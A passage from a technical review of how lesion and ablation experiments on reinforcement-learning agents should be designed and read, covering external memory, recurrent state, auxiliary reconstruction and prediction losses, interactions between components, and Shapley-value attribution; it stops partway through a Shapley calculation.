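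Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, deliberately treat memory and credit assignment as one ability, that of linking events across time. They compare two other numbers. The context length, *K*, is how many steps the agent can process at once. The correlation horizon, ξ, is the delay between an event and the decision that depends on it:

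ξ = step of the decision − last step of the event + 1

In the coloured-square task, the first square disappears after step 75 and the last room begins at step 526, so ξ is 452. An agent with a 500-step context needs only what Cherepanov and colleagues call short-term memory. With a 100-step context, it needs long-term memory, a mechanism that carries information forward from outside that context.

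Ni and colleagues' distinction is more useful for interpreting lesions, because poor memory and poor credit assignment need different remedies. But Cherepanov and colleagues identify a flaw in test design that can hide a memory deficit. They trained a transformer agent with a context of 14 steps to remember an object at the start of a corridor. The agent usually succeeded when the delay varied between 7 and 22 steps, but failed when it was always 22.

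The same could happen in a lesion study. Suppose an agent without external memory can remember the colour for 20 seconds and guesses after that. If the time among the apples is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 seconds, the agent scores ⅔ × 100% + ⅓ × 25% = 75% on average. If the time is always 30 seconds, it scores 25%. The experimenter should fix the delay or report a separate score for each delay.

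Cherepanov and colleagues also found a sign that training can limit an LSTM more than its ability to store information does. LSTM agents that learned to imitate recorded solutions to a T-maze remembered the cue in corridors much longer than those they had trained in. But performance collapsed when agents were trained in corridors 600 or 900 steps long.

### When the recurrent state takes over

If removing the external memory causes no deficit, the agent can do the task without it. The agent may still depend on memory, because its recurrent state can also hold information from earlier steps.

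A recurrent state can support behaviour over surprisingly long periods. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained LSTM agents to reach a given point in unfamiliar virtual houses. The agents had no vision and no external memory. They received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, but they reached the goal 95.1% of the time.

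Wijmans and colleagues then limited the trained agents' memory by recomputing the recurrent state from only the last *k* observations. With *k* = 1, almost every attempt failed. Performance kept improving until *k* was about 1,000, or about 89 metres of travel. These agents had not trained with a short history, so the unfamiliar condition could explain some of the deficit. But agents that trained with a limit of 256 steps also did worse than those with no limit. If an agent with this kind of recurrent memory also had an external memory, removing the external memory might well make no difference.

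This is consistent with the failure of LSTM agents in a 250-step T-maze. A blind agent earns reward for progress towards the goal, so remembering a wall can bring reward soon and often, while remembering the sign in the T-maze brings reward only once, at the end.

Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability*, tested the effect of recurrence in agents modelled on a brain region involved in navigation and memory. The agents were trained on a maze task that rats had also performed, in which the reward was always either in the same place or on the same side of the starting position. One agent had a GRU, and the other had an ordinary feedforward layer in its place. The two did equally well when they could see the whole maze, but only the recurrent agent learned every version of the task when they could see less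 of it. The feedforward agent always turned right, which was correct in three of the four versions, so someone looking only at its average score could easily conclude that it had partial memory.

Pedamonti and colleagues also tested an agent whose recurrent layer was frozen at its random starting weights, and it did not learn all the tasks. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (Wang, He and Jin, 2026) later reported much more success with frozen recurrent layers. In one task, agents had to report a one-bit cue after a delay. A frozen GRU succeeded every time at delays of up to 128 steps, as did a trained one. A frozen linear recurrent unit (LRU) managed 256 steps, and a trained one managed 512. Across 18 other partially observable tasks, the frozen LRU averaged 0.464 and the trained one 0.458.

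An untrained network can do this because every input leaves a trace in its state. If one number in the state shrinks by 1% at each step, about 8% of it remains after 256 steps (0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.08), and the trained layers that follow can learn to detect that remainder. When Wang and colleagues also froze layers that process the recurrent output, the LRU's average fell from 0.464 to 0.392.

Their cue task was easy in one respect, because the inputs during the delay were all zeros. In the coloured-square task, 450 images of apples also leave traces in the recurrent state. Combining information over time may also need trained recurrence, because earlier frozen agents that Wang and colleagues cite failed at counting tasks. So a random recurrent state can preserve a simple cue, but it is not a reliable substitute for a trained one. Some memory should still survive when an experimenter removes an external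 memory but leaves an LSTM in place.

### When the surroundings serve as a store

An agent can also keep information outside itself. For example, Pedamonti and colleagues trained two agents with the whole maze in view, and both failed completely when the cues disappeared after the point where the agent had to turn. The recurrent agent could have learned to remember the cues, but it had relied on them staying in view.

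Other agents create the cues they need. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) found in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* that an agent with no internal memory could learn to time intervals. After the starting signal, it followed a stereotyped path, so its position indicated how much time had passed. They describe this as "autostigmergy", after stigmergy, in which animals coordinate by changing their surroundings.

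Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, give a formal account of how the surroundings can replace memory. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some different observation came before it. A reader who finds the corner of a page folded, for example, knows that the page was once unfolded. They prove that if a history *H* has more than one observation and contains an artifact, there is a sequence *H*′ with one observation fewer such that

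I(*O*ₜ₊₁; *H*) = I(*O*ₜ₊₁; *H*′)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and *O*ₜ₊₁ is the next observation. The shorter history therefore predicts the next observation as well as the longer one does. Roughly, the agent can drop the earlier observation because the artifact already implies it.

One study defines an agent as externalising memory if it would need more internal capacity to perform as well without artifacts in its environment. It measures capacity by the number of weights that learning can change. The agents searched for a goal in a 13 × 13 grid, choosing each move from the current observation alone. With the shortest path drawn on the floor, a simple learning agent with 16 weights per action earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. Each result was an average over 30 seeds.

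That comparison is weak evidence of memory, because a path to the goal guides the agent whether or not it has been there before. Random paths and landmarks also helped at some sizes, which suggests that part of the benefit came from making places easier to tell apart. The most relevant experiment let the agent leave its own trail, which gradually faded. With this trail, an agent with 256 weights per action matched or beat a larger one without a trail, but the result was statistically significant only at that size, out of five tested. The experiments also measure how much an agent has to learn across episodes, which is different from remembering a colour within one.

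In a lesion study, an agent without external memory might still use its position to remember a colour, for example by approaching the last room from the left after red and from the right after blue. To test for this, the experimenter can place the agent at the same spot, facing the same way, whenever it enters the last room. If its choices then fall to chance, it was relying on its position to remember the colour.

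### Wiping, shuffling and swapping memories

Experimenters can learn more by changing specific contents of a trained agent's memory than by removing the whole memory. In the coloured-square task, rows 1 to 75 come from the first room and rows 76 to 525 from the apple room. An experimenter could wipe the first 75 rows just before the agent enters the last room. If accuracy then falls from 95% to 25%, the agent's choices depended on those rows. If it stays at 95%, the colour was available somewhere else by then.

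Wiping the same rows earlier can show where the agent held the colour. If a wipe at step 76 causes failure but a wipe at step 525 does not, the agent must have read the colour from memory while it was in the apple room, and probably kept it in its recurrent state afterwards. As a control, the experimenter should also wipe 75 rows from the apple room. If that does as much harm, the agent is sensitive to any gap in its memory, and we can learn little about the colour from its failure.

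This control matters because irrelevant memories can affect behaviour. In their POPGym Arcade study, Wang and colleagues found that adding noise to one past image, or shuffling the first few observations of an episode, could change agents' later choices. Even in games where the current image shows everything the agent needs, early observations noticeably influenced the agents' estimates of future reward.

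Shuffling an external memory tests how the agent finds information. Changing only the order of the rows should not affect the RMA, because it searches by similarity and sums the results, which gives the same total in any order. If the memory stores each row's contents separately from the label used to find it, a more informative test is to shuffle the contents among the labels. This keeps all the information in the memory but puts it under the wrong labels. If choices fall to chance, the agent relied on finding the right row. If they stay correct, it may be reading a blend of the whole memory, in which the first colour has left a trace.

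Swapping memories between episodes gives the most specific prediction. In an episode that began with a red square, an experimenter can replace the agent's external memory, just before the last room, with one from an episode that began with a blue square. If the agent then goes to the blue square, the contents of the memory determine its choice. If it goes to the red square, the colour is in its recurrent state or its surroundings. If it chooses at random, the memory may conflict with one of those other sources, or the foreign memory may have disrupted the agent in general. Swapping in a memory from another red episode can separate these two explanations, because it should remove a conflict between colours but not a general disruption.

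Wijmans and colleagues did a related transplant with their blind agents. After an agent reached its goal, they gave its final recurrent state to a second agent, which then made the same journey. They measured path efficiency, which is 100% for an agent that always succeeds by the shortest route. The first agent scored 62.9% and the second 85.0%. Second agents that started with an empty state, or with one from an untrained network, scored about 13 points lower. So only about 13 points of the 22-point improvement came from what the first agent had stored.

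The transplant shows that the first agent's state contained useful information about the house. But the second agent had also trained with transplanted states, so it could have learned to use information that the first agent stored but never used. To find out whether the first agent relied on this information, an experimenter would have to replace its state partway through a journey with one from a different house and see whether it turned where that house had a door.

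## What does it mean when an agent fails without a reconstruction loss?

A reconstruction loss affects a trained agent only through its weights, whereas a memory remains part of the agent when it acts. In the RMA study, LSTM+Mem, which was trained without reconstruction, failed to match colours. This shows that training worked less well without the loss, but not that the successful RMA reconstructs the coloured square, or anything else, while choosing where to go.

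*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version of Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model. This network predicts how observations and rewards follow from actions. During training, a decoder rebuilds each image from the model's internal state. But the actor, which chooses actions, takes the internal state directly as input. It is also trained on imagined sequences of events, which consist of internal states rather than images.

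The deficit shows that learning needed some signal that the reconstruction loss supplied. Identifying that signal and what it changed takes further experiments.

### From the loss to the choice

In an agent like the RMA, reconstruction affects the score through several steps. The loss changes the encoder's weights, which changes the records written to memory and the information that memory searches return. The policy then learns to act on that information. A failure at any step could produce the same deficit.

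The most direct test of the first step is to block the loss's gradient. If *z* is the internal state, the encoder's weights θ change in proportion to

(∂*L*(reward)/∂*z* + λ ∂*L*(reconstruction)/∂*z*) × ∂*z*/∂θ

A stop-gradient operation sets one of the terms in brackets to zero without changing *z*. If the experimenter blocks the reconstruction term, the decoder still learns to rebuild images from whatever *z* contains, but its errors no longer affect the encoder, which learns as it would with no reconstruction loss.

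The main advantage of blocking is that it also works on reward, which can't be removed without leaving the policy nothing to learn from. Blocking the reward gradient at *z* lets the policy keep learning from reward while reconstruction alone shapes the representation, so the experimenter can compare the two signals on equal terms.

Decoding tests whether the agent's memory contains the right information. After training, the experimenter freezes the agent and trains a small classifier to read the first colour from the stored rows. If the classifier succeeds with the RMA's rows but not with LSTM+Mem's, reward alone failed to get the colour into memory. If it succeeds with both, the problem arises after storage. The experimenter should run the same test on an untrained agent, since even random weights preserve a lot of information about the input.

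Information can also be present in a record but too weak for the memory search to use. Suppose every row has a background part of length 1, identical in all rows, and an object part of length 0.1, which points in a perpendicular direction for each different object. The cosine between rows for two different objects is 1/(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99, compared with 1 for the same object. With β at 5, the search gives the right row only about 5% more weight than a wrong one, although a classifier could tell the objects apart perfectly. If training lengthens the object part to 1, the cosine for different objects falls to 0.5, and the right row gets about 12 times as much weight as a wrong one. A reconstruction loss could therefore improve retrieval without adding any information that a classifier would detect.

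To test the later steps, the experimenter can freeze the encoder from a trained RMA and train a new agent around it on reward alone. If the new agent matches colours, the reconstruction loss helps by shaping the encoder's weights. If it fails, the loss probably also helped elsewhere, for example in the part of the network that produces the memory keys.

Switching the loss off midway through training shows how long the agent needs it. If the score does not fall as training continues, the agent needed the loss only to get started. If the score falls, reward-driven updates may be degrading the representation, in which case freezing the encoder at the switch should prevent the decline. Varying the loss weight λ also helps, because a poorly chosen value can make a helpful loss look useless or harmful.

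None of these tests shows whether the signal had to come from reconstruction. To find out, the experimenter has to replace the reconstruction loss with a different one.

### Learning a name from one example

*Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (Hill, Tieleman et al., 2020) describes a task that agents failed without a reconstruction loss. In a simulated 3D room, the agent looked at three objects in turn, and the environment named each one with a nonsense word ("This is a dax"). The objects then moved to new positions, and the agent had to pick up the one that matched an instruction. The environment reassigned the names at random in every episode, so the agent had to learn them afresh. An agent choosing at random would succeed a third of the time.

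Hill and colleagues trained four kinds of agent, each with and without a loss for reconstructing both the image and the words. The first had only an LSTM. The second, the differentiable neural computer (DNC), added an external memory whose rows mixed vision and language. The third used a transformer, and the fourth had a "dual-coding" memory, which stores what the agent sees, indexed by the words it receives at that moment. The accuracies below are averages over five seeds after a billion steps of training.

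| Agent | Without reconstruction | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| DNC | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Transformer | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Dual-coding memory | 0.33 | 0.98 |

A short learning window probably does not explain the left-hand column, because the window was 128 steps and a well-trained agent needs only about 80 to 120 steps for an episode. Seeing and lifting objects were not the main obstacle either, since a standard LSTM agent learned to follow instructions when each object kept the same name from one episode to the next.

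The dual-coding memory files its records under the right words by design, yet it also stayed at chance without reconstruction, so the filing can't have been the problem. The visual records may have been too poor to identify the objects, or the policy may have succeeded too rarely to learn how to search.

The LSTM with reconstruction, a combination the RMA study did not include, averaged 0.61. This shows that reconstruction can help an agent with no external memory, but the standard deviation across seeds was 0.27, so some runs probably learned the task fairly well while others hardly improved on guessing. In a two-object version of the task in the 3D environment DeepMind Lab, the same combination scored 0.50, which is chance, while the dual-coding agent averaged 0.80.

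Hill and colleagues found that their agents needed more than reward, but did not try any other loss in place of reconstruction. Reconstructing images and words provides a description of the objects, a description of the words, and an error to learn from at every step. A loss that supplied only one of these might have been enough.

### A loss that trains only position

An image contains so much information that it is hard to tell which part an agent needed to encode. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes removing a much narrower loss, which trained the agent to report its own position. The environment, ForageWorld, is a grid of up to 96 × 96 squares, of which the agent sees only the surrounding 9 × 11. The agent has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when tired and avoid predators. Food runs out locally, so the agent must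 leave a patch and come back later. The layout changes with every episode, and the reward at each step depends on whether health, food, drink and energy are above half their maximum.

The agents had a GRU with 512 units and no external memory. An extra output estimated the agent's position relative to its starting point, and the loss was the squared error:

*L*(position) = E[‖*p̂*ₜ − *p*ₜ‖²]

Here *p*ₜ is the true position and *p̂*ₜ the estimate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues gave the loss a weight of 0.025 to balance performance against how well the network encoded position. Strictly speaking, this is not a reconstruction loss, because the observation does not include the position. The agent has to work it out by tracking its own movements.

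Across five seeds, agents trained without the position loss did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. To find out why, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted linear decoders, which estimate position as a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the recurrent state. They fitted each decoder to the first three-quarters of an episode and tested it on the rest. The decoders beat chance for positions up to 50–100 steps in the past or future when agents had trained with the loss, and did no better than chance when agents had trained without it. The researchers conclude that reward alone did not lead the network to encode position, and that this caused the poorer performance in large arenas.

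Decoding position from agents trained with the loss mostly confirms that the training worked, because the loss shaped the recurrent state so that a small output network could read position from it. The failure to decode position from agents trained without the loss is more informative, but it shows only that their state did not encode position in a form the decoder could read. These agents could instead have tracked the direction to the last lake, or encoded position in a way that a weighted sum cannot recover. Whatever they tracked was good enough for small arenas.

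The two deficits could also occur together without one causing the other. The position loss gives the GRU an error to learn from at every step, which could make it better at retaining information of any kind, including where the agent last saw a predator. One control would be a loss that requires as much memory but has no use in foraging, such as one that trains the GRU to output a running total of random numbers added to the input. If this also improved scores in large arenas, position would not be the explanation.

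The position account also has trouble explaining the agents' movements. If an agent in a large arena critically depends on knowing its position, removing that knowledge should change its routes, for instance by making its returns to food less direct. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues report in their appendix that removing the reconstruction loss had little effect on movement patterns. By contrast, an agent with no recurrence got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. The researchers also write that the drop in performance is not evident from reward curves and predator milestones, and they give no figure for its size.

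Overall movement patterns may be too coarse to reveal a few missed returns to patches. Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed 7,978 decisions by agents with the position loss about which patch to revisit, and found that the agents favoured patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows. The same analysis of agents without the loss would be a much better test of whether they navigate differently.

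### Blocking and replacing reconstruction in Dreamer

The clearest evidence about reconstruction itself now comes from Dreamer. Hafner and colleagues tested two altered versions of the agent on 14 varied tasks. They stopped gradients for predicting reward and future value from changing the world model's representation in one version, and gradients for reconstruction in the other. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. This comparison isolates reconstruction better than MERLIN's "only return decoder" lesion, which also removed the KL term and the learned prior.

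A poor representation can harm Dreamer in two ways. The actor uses the representation to choose actions, and it learns from imagined sequences that the world model generates in that same representation. The blocking experiment measures both effects together, so some of the deficit may come from poor training sequences rather than from missing information when the actor chooses an action.

Hafner and colleagues suggested that later versions could exploit this reliance on reconstruction by pretraining without supervision. The Dreamer agents have since moved towards learning from recordings. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, presents Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft purely from recorded data.

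Other researchers have asked whether a different loss could do the decoder's job. One candidate is self-prediction, in which the network predicts its own next internal state instead of the next image. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a simple form of this loss:

*L*(self-prediction) = |*f*(φ(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)) − φ(*x*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ₊₁)|²

Here φ is an encoder that turns an observation *x* and an action *a* into an internal state, and *f* predicts the next state from the current one. φ can minimise the loss by giving the same output for every input, which makes every prediction perfect but leaves no information in the state. Researchers call this collapse, and most of the design work in self-predictive agents goes into preventing it.

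In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) removed Dreamer's reconstruction loss and trained the agent to predict the embedding of the next image, which is the list of numbers the encoder produces from it. The new loss falls as the cosine similarity between the predicted and true embeddings rises. To prevent collapse, they blocked the gradient through the true embedding and made the predictor learn about 67 times as fast as the encoder.

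They tested the agent on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. Its score gives extra weight to discovering new achievements, so raising the success rate of one achievement from 0% to 1% counts for more than raising another from 90% to 100%.

| What trains the world model, besides its other losses | Crafter score (%) |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction (DreamerV3) | 14.5 ± 1.6 |
| Nothing in place of reconstruction | 3.2 ± 1.2 |
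| Predicting the next embedding (Dreamer-CDP) | 16.2 ± 2.1 |
| Predicting the next embedding, reward gradient blocked | 12.7 ± 1.6 |
| Predicting the next embedding, KL terms removed | 6.3 ± 1.9 |
| Predicting actions and values (MuDreamer) | 7.3 ± 2.6 |
| Matching altered copies of images (DreamerPro) | 4.7 ± 0.5 |

Removing reconstruction lowered the score by 11.3 points, and predicting embeddings instead recovered all of them. The agent evidently needed a detailed training signal from its observations, but it didn't need to reconstruct them. Blocking the reward gradient did fairly little harm, which agrees with the result for DreamerV3. Without the KL terms, the agent scored 6.3, so the embedding-prediction loss was not sufficient by itself.

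The gap between 16.2 and 14.5 is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10), and Dreamer earned more total reward, 11.7 to 9.8. Hauri and Zenke also took Dreamer's score from earlier publications, and their agent used a training ratio of 32 instead of 512, so it learned much less from each step of experience. The agent that scored 3.2 was Dreamer-CDP with its new loss switched off. If it kept the slow encoder learning rate that suited that loss, a version tuned to work without any replacement for reconstruction might have done somewhat better, but that is very unlikely to explain most of the 13-point gap.

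Anyone who had tried only the MuDreamer and DreamerPro losses could easily have concluded from their scores that Crafter requires reconstruction. If an agent succeeds with a different loss, reconstruction is unnecessary, but an agent that fails may just have been given a poor replacement.

### When reconstruction gets in the way

In a 64 × 64 pixel image, an object that covers four pixels accounts for about 0.1% of a pixel-by-pixel reconstruction loss, so a network can nearly minimise the loss while ignoring the object. This is a serious problem when the agent needs to see a distant target, but a minor one when it needs to see a large coloured square.

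Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, tested this by shrinking the important objects in five simulated control tasks. They made the target for a robot arm a third of its usual size, for example, and the pole that a cart has to balance a twentieth of its usual width. Their agent has no decoder. It compares features of the image embedding with features that a simple projection computes from the internal state, using the correlation *C*ᵢⱼ between feature *i* of one and feature *j* of the other:

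*L* = Σᵢ (1 − *C*ᵢᵢ)² + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ²

The first term makes matching features agree, and the second stops different features from duplicating each other. A state that never changes can't satisfy the first term, so the loss also prevents collapse. Because correlation does not depend on scale, a feature that corresponds to a few pixels can count as much as one that corresponds to the whole background.

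R2-Dreamer clearly beat DreamerV3 on the tasks with small objects, while the two were about level on 20 standard control tasks. The official DreamerV3 code differs from Morihira and colleagues' code in other ways, but a general difference in quality should have shown up on the standard tasks too. In their code, removing the decoder also cut the training time for a million steps from 7.0 hours to 4.4. Lesion studies usually compare agents at equal numbers of steps, so they leave out the extra training time that reconstruction takes.

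Different losses can lead an agent to keep different information. Suppose each image comes down to two numbers, a flickering background with a variance of 100 and a steady cue with a variance of 1, and the internal state has room for only one of them. Keeping the background leaves a reconstruction error of 1, while keeping the cue leaves an error of 100, so reconstruction favours the background. For self-prediction, assume the state must have a variance of 1, which prevents it from collapsing to a constant. If the flicker is random, its current value doesn't help to predict the next, so the error is at least 1. The steady cue's next value can be predicted perfectly from its current one, so the error is 0 and self-prediction favours the cue.

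Self-prediction, though, favours information that is predictable, whether or not it is useful. An agent trained this way could learn to represent a ticking clock on the wall, and it would discard a random flash even if the flash indicated which way to turn. Only a signal tied to reward can separate useful information from information that is merely large or predictable.

Prediction over time seems to help most when the world has a lasting layout. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained NE-Dreamer, a Dreamer variant, on four navigation and memory tasks in DeepMind Lab. A transformer predicts the next image's embedding from the history of internal states, with a loss like R2-Dreamer's. The policy does not use the transformer's output, so the transformer affects behaviour only through training, as a decoder does.

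With equal model sizes and five seeds each, NE-Dreamer did much better than both DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer on all four tasks. When Bredis and colleagues trained NE-Dreamer to match the current embedding instead of the next one, it lost nearly all of its advantage. It also performed much worse without the transformer. On standard control tasks, where memory matters less, NE-Dreamer and DreamerV3 performed about equally well.

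Bredis and colleagues then froze the agents and trained new decoders to draw images from their internal states. In the examples they show, NE-Dreamer's state kept the important objects from one step to the next. In R2-Dreamer, and even in DreamerV3, which was trained to reconstruct pixels, the objects appeared and then faded. These are only a few examples, but they are better evidence than the decoding of position in ForageWorld, because NE-Dreamer was never trained to make pixels recoverable.

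The result may not carry over to the coloured squares. In a maze, remembering a room helps the agent predict what it will see when it returns. Remembering the first colour doesn't help it predict which apples come next or what the last room contains, since that room has all four colours whatever the first one was. Like reconstruction, predicting the next image would therefore do little to train the recurrent state to keep the colour, though it could still help to get the colour into an external memory.

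Removing the same auxiliary loss can hurt or help an agent, depending on the task. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* reports that self-prediction was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. It suggests that the extra loss helps the network retain information when the reward is uninformative. If so, removing an auxiliary loss should do the most damage where rewards are rare. An experimenter could test this by varying how often the same task gives rewards.

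## How is credit divided when components depend on each other?

The Memory Recall Agent, which Fortunato and colleagues described in 2019, has both an external memory and an auxiliary loss. Its average training score fell by 15.3 points when they left out the memory, by 14.2 when they left out the loss, and by 19.9 when they left out both. The two separate drops add up to 29.5 points, which overstates the components' combined contribution by 9.6 points.

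### The Memory Recall Agent

The agent has five components:

- An image network turns each image into an embedding.
- An LSTM receives the embedding and the result of the latest memory read, and chooses actions.
- An external memory gains a row at every step, which holds the embedding and the LSTM's state. A read returns a weighted average of the states in the ten rows that best match the agent's query.
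- A contrastive predictive loss (CPC) trains the LSTM's state to predict the embeddings of future images, typically up to 10 or 50 steps ahead.
- "Jumpy backpropagation" trains the memory search. The learning signal from a read goes straight to the weights that compute the keys of the stored rows, skipping all the steps in between.

That signal stops at the keys and never reaches the weights that produced a row's contents, so the agent can learn from a bad read to search differently but not to store something else. The contents improve only if another signal improves the embedding or the LSTM's state, and CPC supplies one at every step. This is a plausible reason why the memory and CPC depend on each other.

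Fortunato and colleagues trained the agent separately on 13 tasks. Four imitate tests from a psychology laboratory, four require the agent to find the difference between two rooms, four involve returning to a goal, and one involves working out the order of a chain of objects. To average over such different tasks, they rescaled the scores so that an agent acting at random gets 0 and a human gets 100.

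They could use an LSTM or a feedforward network as the controller, include or omit the memory, and add CPC, a reconstruction loss or neither. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible agents, of which they trained nine. A tenth version was the full agent without jumpy backpropagation, which did worse on five tasks and about equally well on the rest. The other nine had these average training scores:

| Controller and memory | No auxiliary loss | CPC | Reconstruction |
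|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, no memory | 33.9 | Not run | Not run |
| Feedforward, memory | 42.3 | 62.6 | 63.1 |
| LSTM, no memory | 73.0 | 77.6 | Not run |
| LSTM, memory | 78.7 | 92.9 (full agent) | 82.2 |

### Measuring an interaction

Four of these agents form a small factorial design, the kind that Paxton used on speech systems in 1976. They all have an LSTM, and they cover every combination of memory and CPC. Starting from the plain LSTM agent, memory alone adds 5.7 points and CPC alone adds 4.6. If the two worked independently, adding both would bring 10.3 points. It brings 19.9, and the excess is the interaction:

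interaction = score with both − score with memory only − score with CPC only + score with neither

= 92.9 − 78.7 − 77.6 + 73.0 = 9.6

The two deficits add up to more than the full agent's total gain over the plain agent, and the excess equals the interaction. Removing either component from the full agent eliminates the whole interaction, so summing the deficits counts it twice. Summing the gains from adding each component separately to the plain agent leaves it out, because the interaction only appears when both are present. Memory adds 5.7 points to a plain LSTM agent and 15.3 to one that already has CPC, and neither figure is more correct than the other.

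The interaction is much less certain than it looks. The published errors for the four scores are 3.9, 5.8, 4.6 and 6.9. If they are independent, the error of the interaction is

√(3.9² + 5.8² + 4.6² + 6.9²) ≈ 10.8

which is larger than the interaction itself. The averages are compatible with anything from −12 to about +31. The deficit from removing the memory is better established, at 15.3 ± 6.0, because it involves only two scores. In general, when all the scores are equally noisy, an interaction has twice the variance of a deficit, so measuring it equally precisely takes twice as many training runs per agent. Fortunato and colleagues had three.

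Individual tasks can give a clearer answer. In the basic version of Spot the Difference, the agent visits two rooms joined by a corridor and has to find which of two blocks has changed colour. The plain LSTM agent scored 0.46, which is about chance. With memory it scored 0.47, with CPC 0.54 and with both 0.90. The gain from adding both is 0.35 larger than the sum of their separate gains, with an error of about 0.08 on this interaction. Removing memory from the full agent lowers its score by 0.36, removing CPC lowers it by 0.43, and removing both lowers it by 0.44, so either lesion alone causes most of the drop. The gain also depends on the kind of training loss, since the agent with memory scored only 0.46 when reconstruction replaced CPC.

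Fortunato and colleagues report that memory and CPC had a "synergistic effect" on seven of the 13 tasks in training. Applying the formula to their published rewards for each task gives a positive interaction on 11. If chance alone decided the sign, 11 or more would be positive only about 1% of the time. This is better evidence of an interaction than the overall average.

But the interaction can be positive even when both components do harm. In What Then Where, the agent sees a handwritten digit, sees it again among three others, and then has to look towards the place where it was. A human earns 50 points. The plain LSTM agent earned 37.2, the agent with memory 26.2, the agent with CPC 24.2, and the agent with both 24.2. The formula gives 24.2 − 26.2 − 24.2 + 37.2 = 11.0. Memory and CPC each lowered the score, and the interaction is positive only because adding the second lowered it hardly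 any further. Rescaled to human performance, the interaction is 22 points, which adds 22/13 ≈ 1.7 points to the average of 9.6. So more than a sixth of the apparent synergy comes from a task on which the agent scored best with neither component.

Single lesions of the full agent would not reveal this problem. On What Then Where, removing the memory changed the score by 0.01 points, and removing CPC raised it by 2, well within the error. Removing both raised it by 13, though the runs varied a lot and the error on that gain was about 5.5 points.

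A ceiling effect can also make an interaction undetectable. On a task that requires the agent to remember which way to look for each picture, the LSTM agent with memory earned all 50 available points. Removing CPC from the full agent did not lower the score, but this task could not have shown a benefit from CPC because the score without it was already the maximum.

### Reconstruction with and without an LSTM

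Reconstruction added 20.8 points to the feedforward agent with memory, but only 3.5 to the LSTM agent with memory. The difference of 17.3 points has an error of about 13.7, so the training scores leave some doubt about whether the feedforward agent benefits more. Fortunato and colleagues also tested the trained agents on versions of the tasks with new objects, colours or goal positions, and with sizes or delays not used in training. Reconstruction added 17.6 points to the feedforward agent and 4.2 to the LSTM agent at intermediate sizes, and 18.4 and 5.6 at the largest sizes. The feedforward agent therefore gained more in these tests too, though they aren't a full replication because they used the same trained agents.

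This may be because an LSTM already gives the agent a second way to carry information forward, which leaves less for better memory records to add. Whatever the reason, a researcher could have called reconstruction essential or a minor refinement, depending on whether they had studied only the feedforward agents or only the LSTM agents.

The table does not show how reconstruction interacts with memory, because nobody trained the LSTM agent with reconstruction but without memory. The RMA study also lacks this agent. Hill and colleagues' experiment on learning names from one example includes it, and the interaction calculated from their accuracies varies greatly with the type of memory. The differentiable neural computer's memory hardly helped with or without reconstruction, so the interaction is only 0.64 − 0.34 − 0.61 + 0.33 = 0.02. For the dual-coding memory, it is 0.98 − 0.33 − 0.61 + 0.33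 = 0.37. "Memory" and "reconstruction" are evidently too broad as categories to have a single interaction.

### Components that cover for each other

Suppose an agent in the coloured-square task keeps the first colour in both its external memory and its recurrent state, and can use either. It picks the right square 95% of the time, and still does if the experimenter disables only the memory or only the recurrent state. If the experimenter disables both, its accuracy falls to 25%. Each single lesion causes no deficit, although the two parts together account for all 70 points of the agent's advantage over guessing. The interaction is 95 − 95 − 95 + 25 = −70, and a negative interaction is a sign of redundancy.

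Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, found a strong case of redundancy in a language-model agent. The agent translates mathematical statements from English into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It had up to three tools: a search for existing Lean definitions, feedback from the Lean compiler, and first drafts from a specialised translation model. The researchers tested all eight combinations of these tools on 400 theorems and counted the translations that compiled and kept the original meaning.

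| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| No compiler feedback, no drafts | 19.75% | 33.00% |
| No compiler feedback, drafts | 24.50% | 36.00% |
| Compiler feedback, no drafts | 61.25% | 62.00% |
| Compiler feedback, drafts | 58.75% | 60.50% |

Search adds 13.25 points to a model with no tools, but removing it from the full agent lowers the score by only 1.75. Zhang and colleagues explain that the compiler's messages already contain what the agent would have looked up. Without drafts, the interaction between search and feedback is 62.00 − 61.25 − 33.00 + 19.75 = −12.5 points. The version with no tools was a single attempt by the model, while the others could work in many steps, so some of the 13.25 points may come from the extra steps rather than the search. An agent with drafts does not have this problem as a baseline, and adding search to it still raised the score by 11.5 points.

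Zhang and colleagues summarise each tool by its main effect, which is the average score of the four agents that have the tool minus the average of the four that lack it. Search has a main effect of 6.8 points, but no pair of agents in the table shows a gain close to that. Search adds about 12 points without compiler feedback and about 1 with it.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the people who contributed to them. The same method can divide an agent's score among its components. If the agent is built by adding components one at a time, a component's Shapley value is how much the score rises when that component is added, averaged over all possible orders.

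With only memory and CPC, there are two orders. Memory brings 5.7 points if it goes in first and 15.3 if it goes in second:

memory: (5.7 + 15.3)/2 = 10.5

CPC: (4.6 + 14.2)/2 = 9.4

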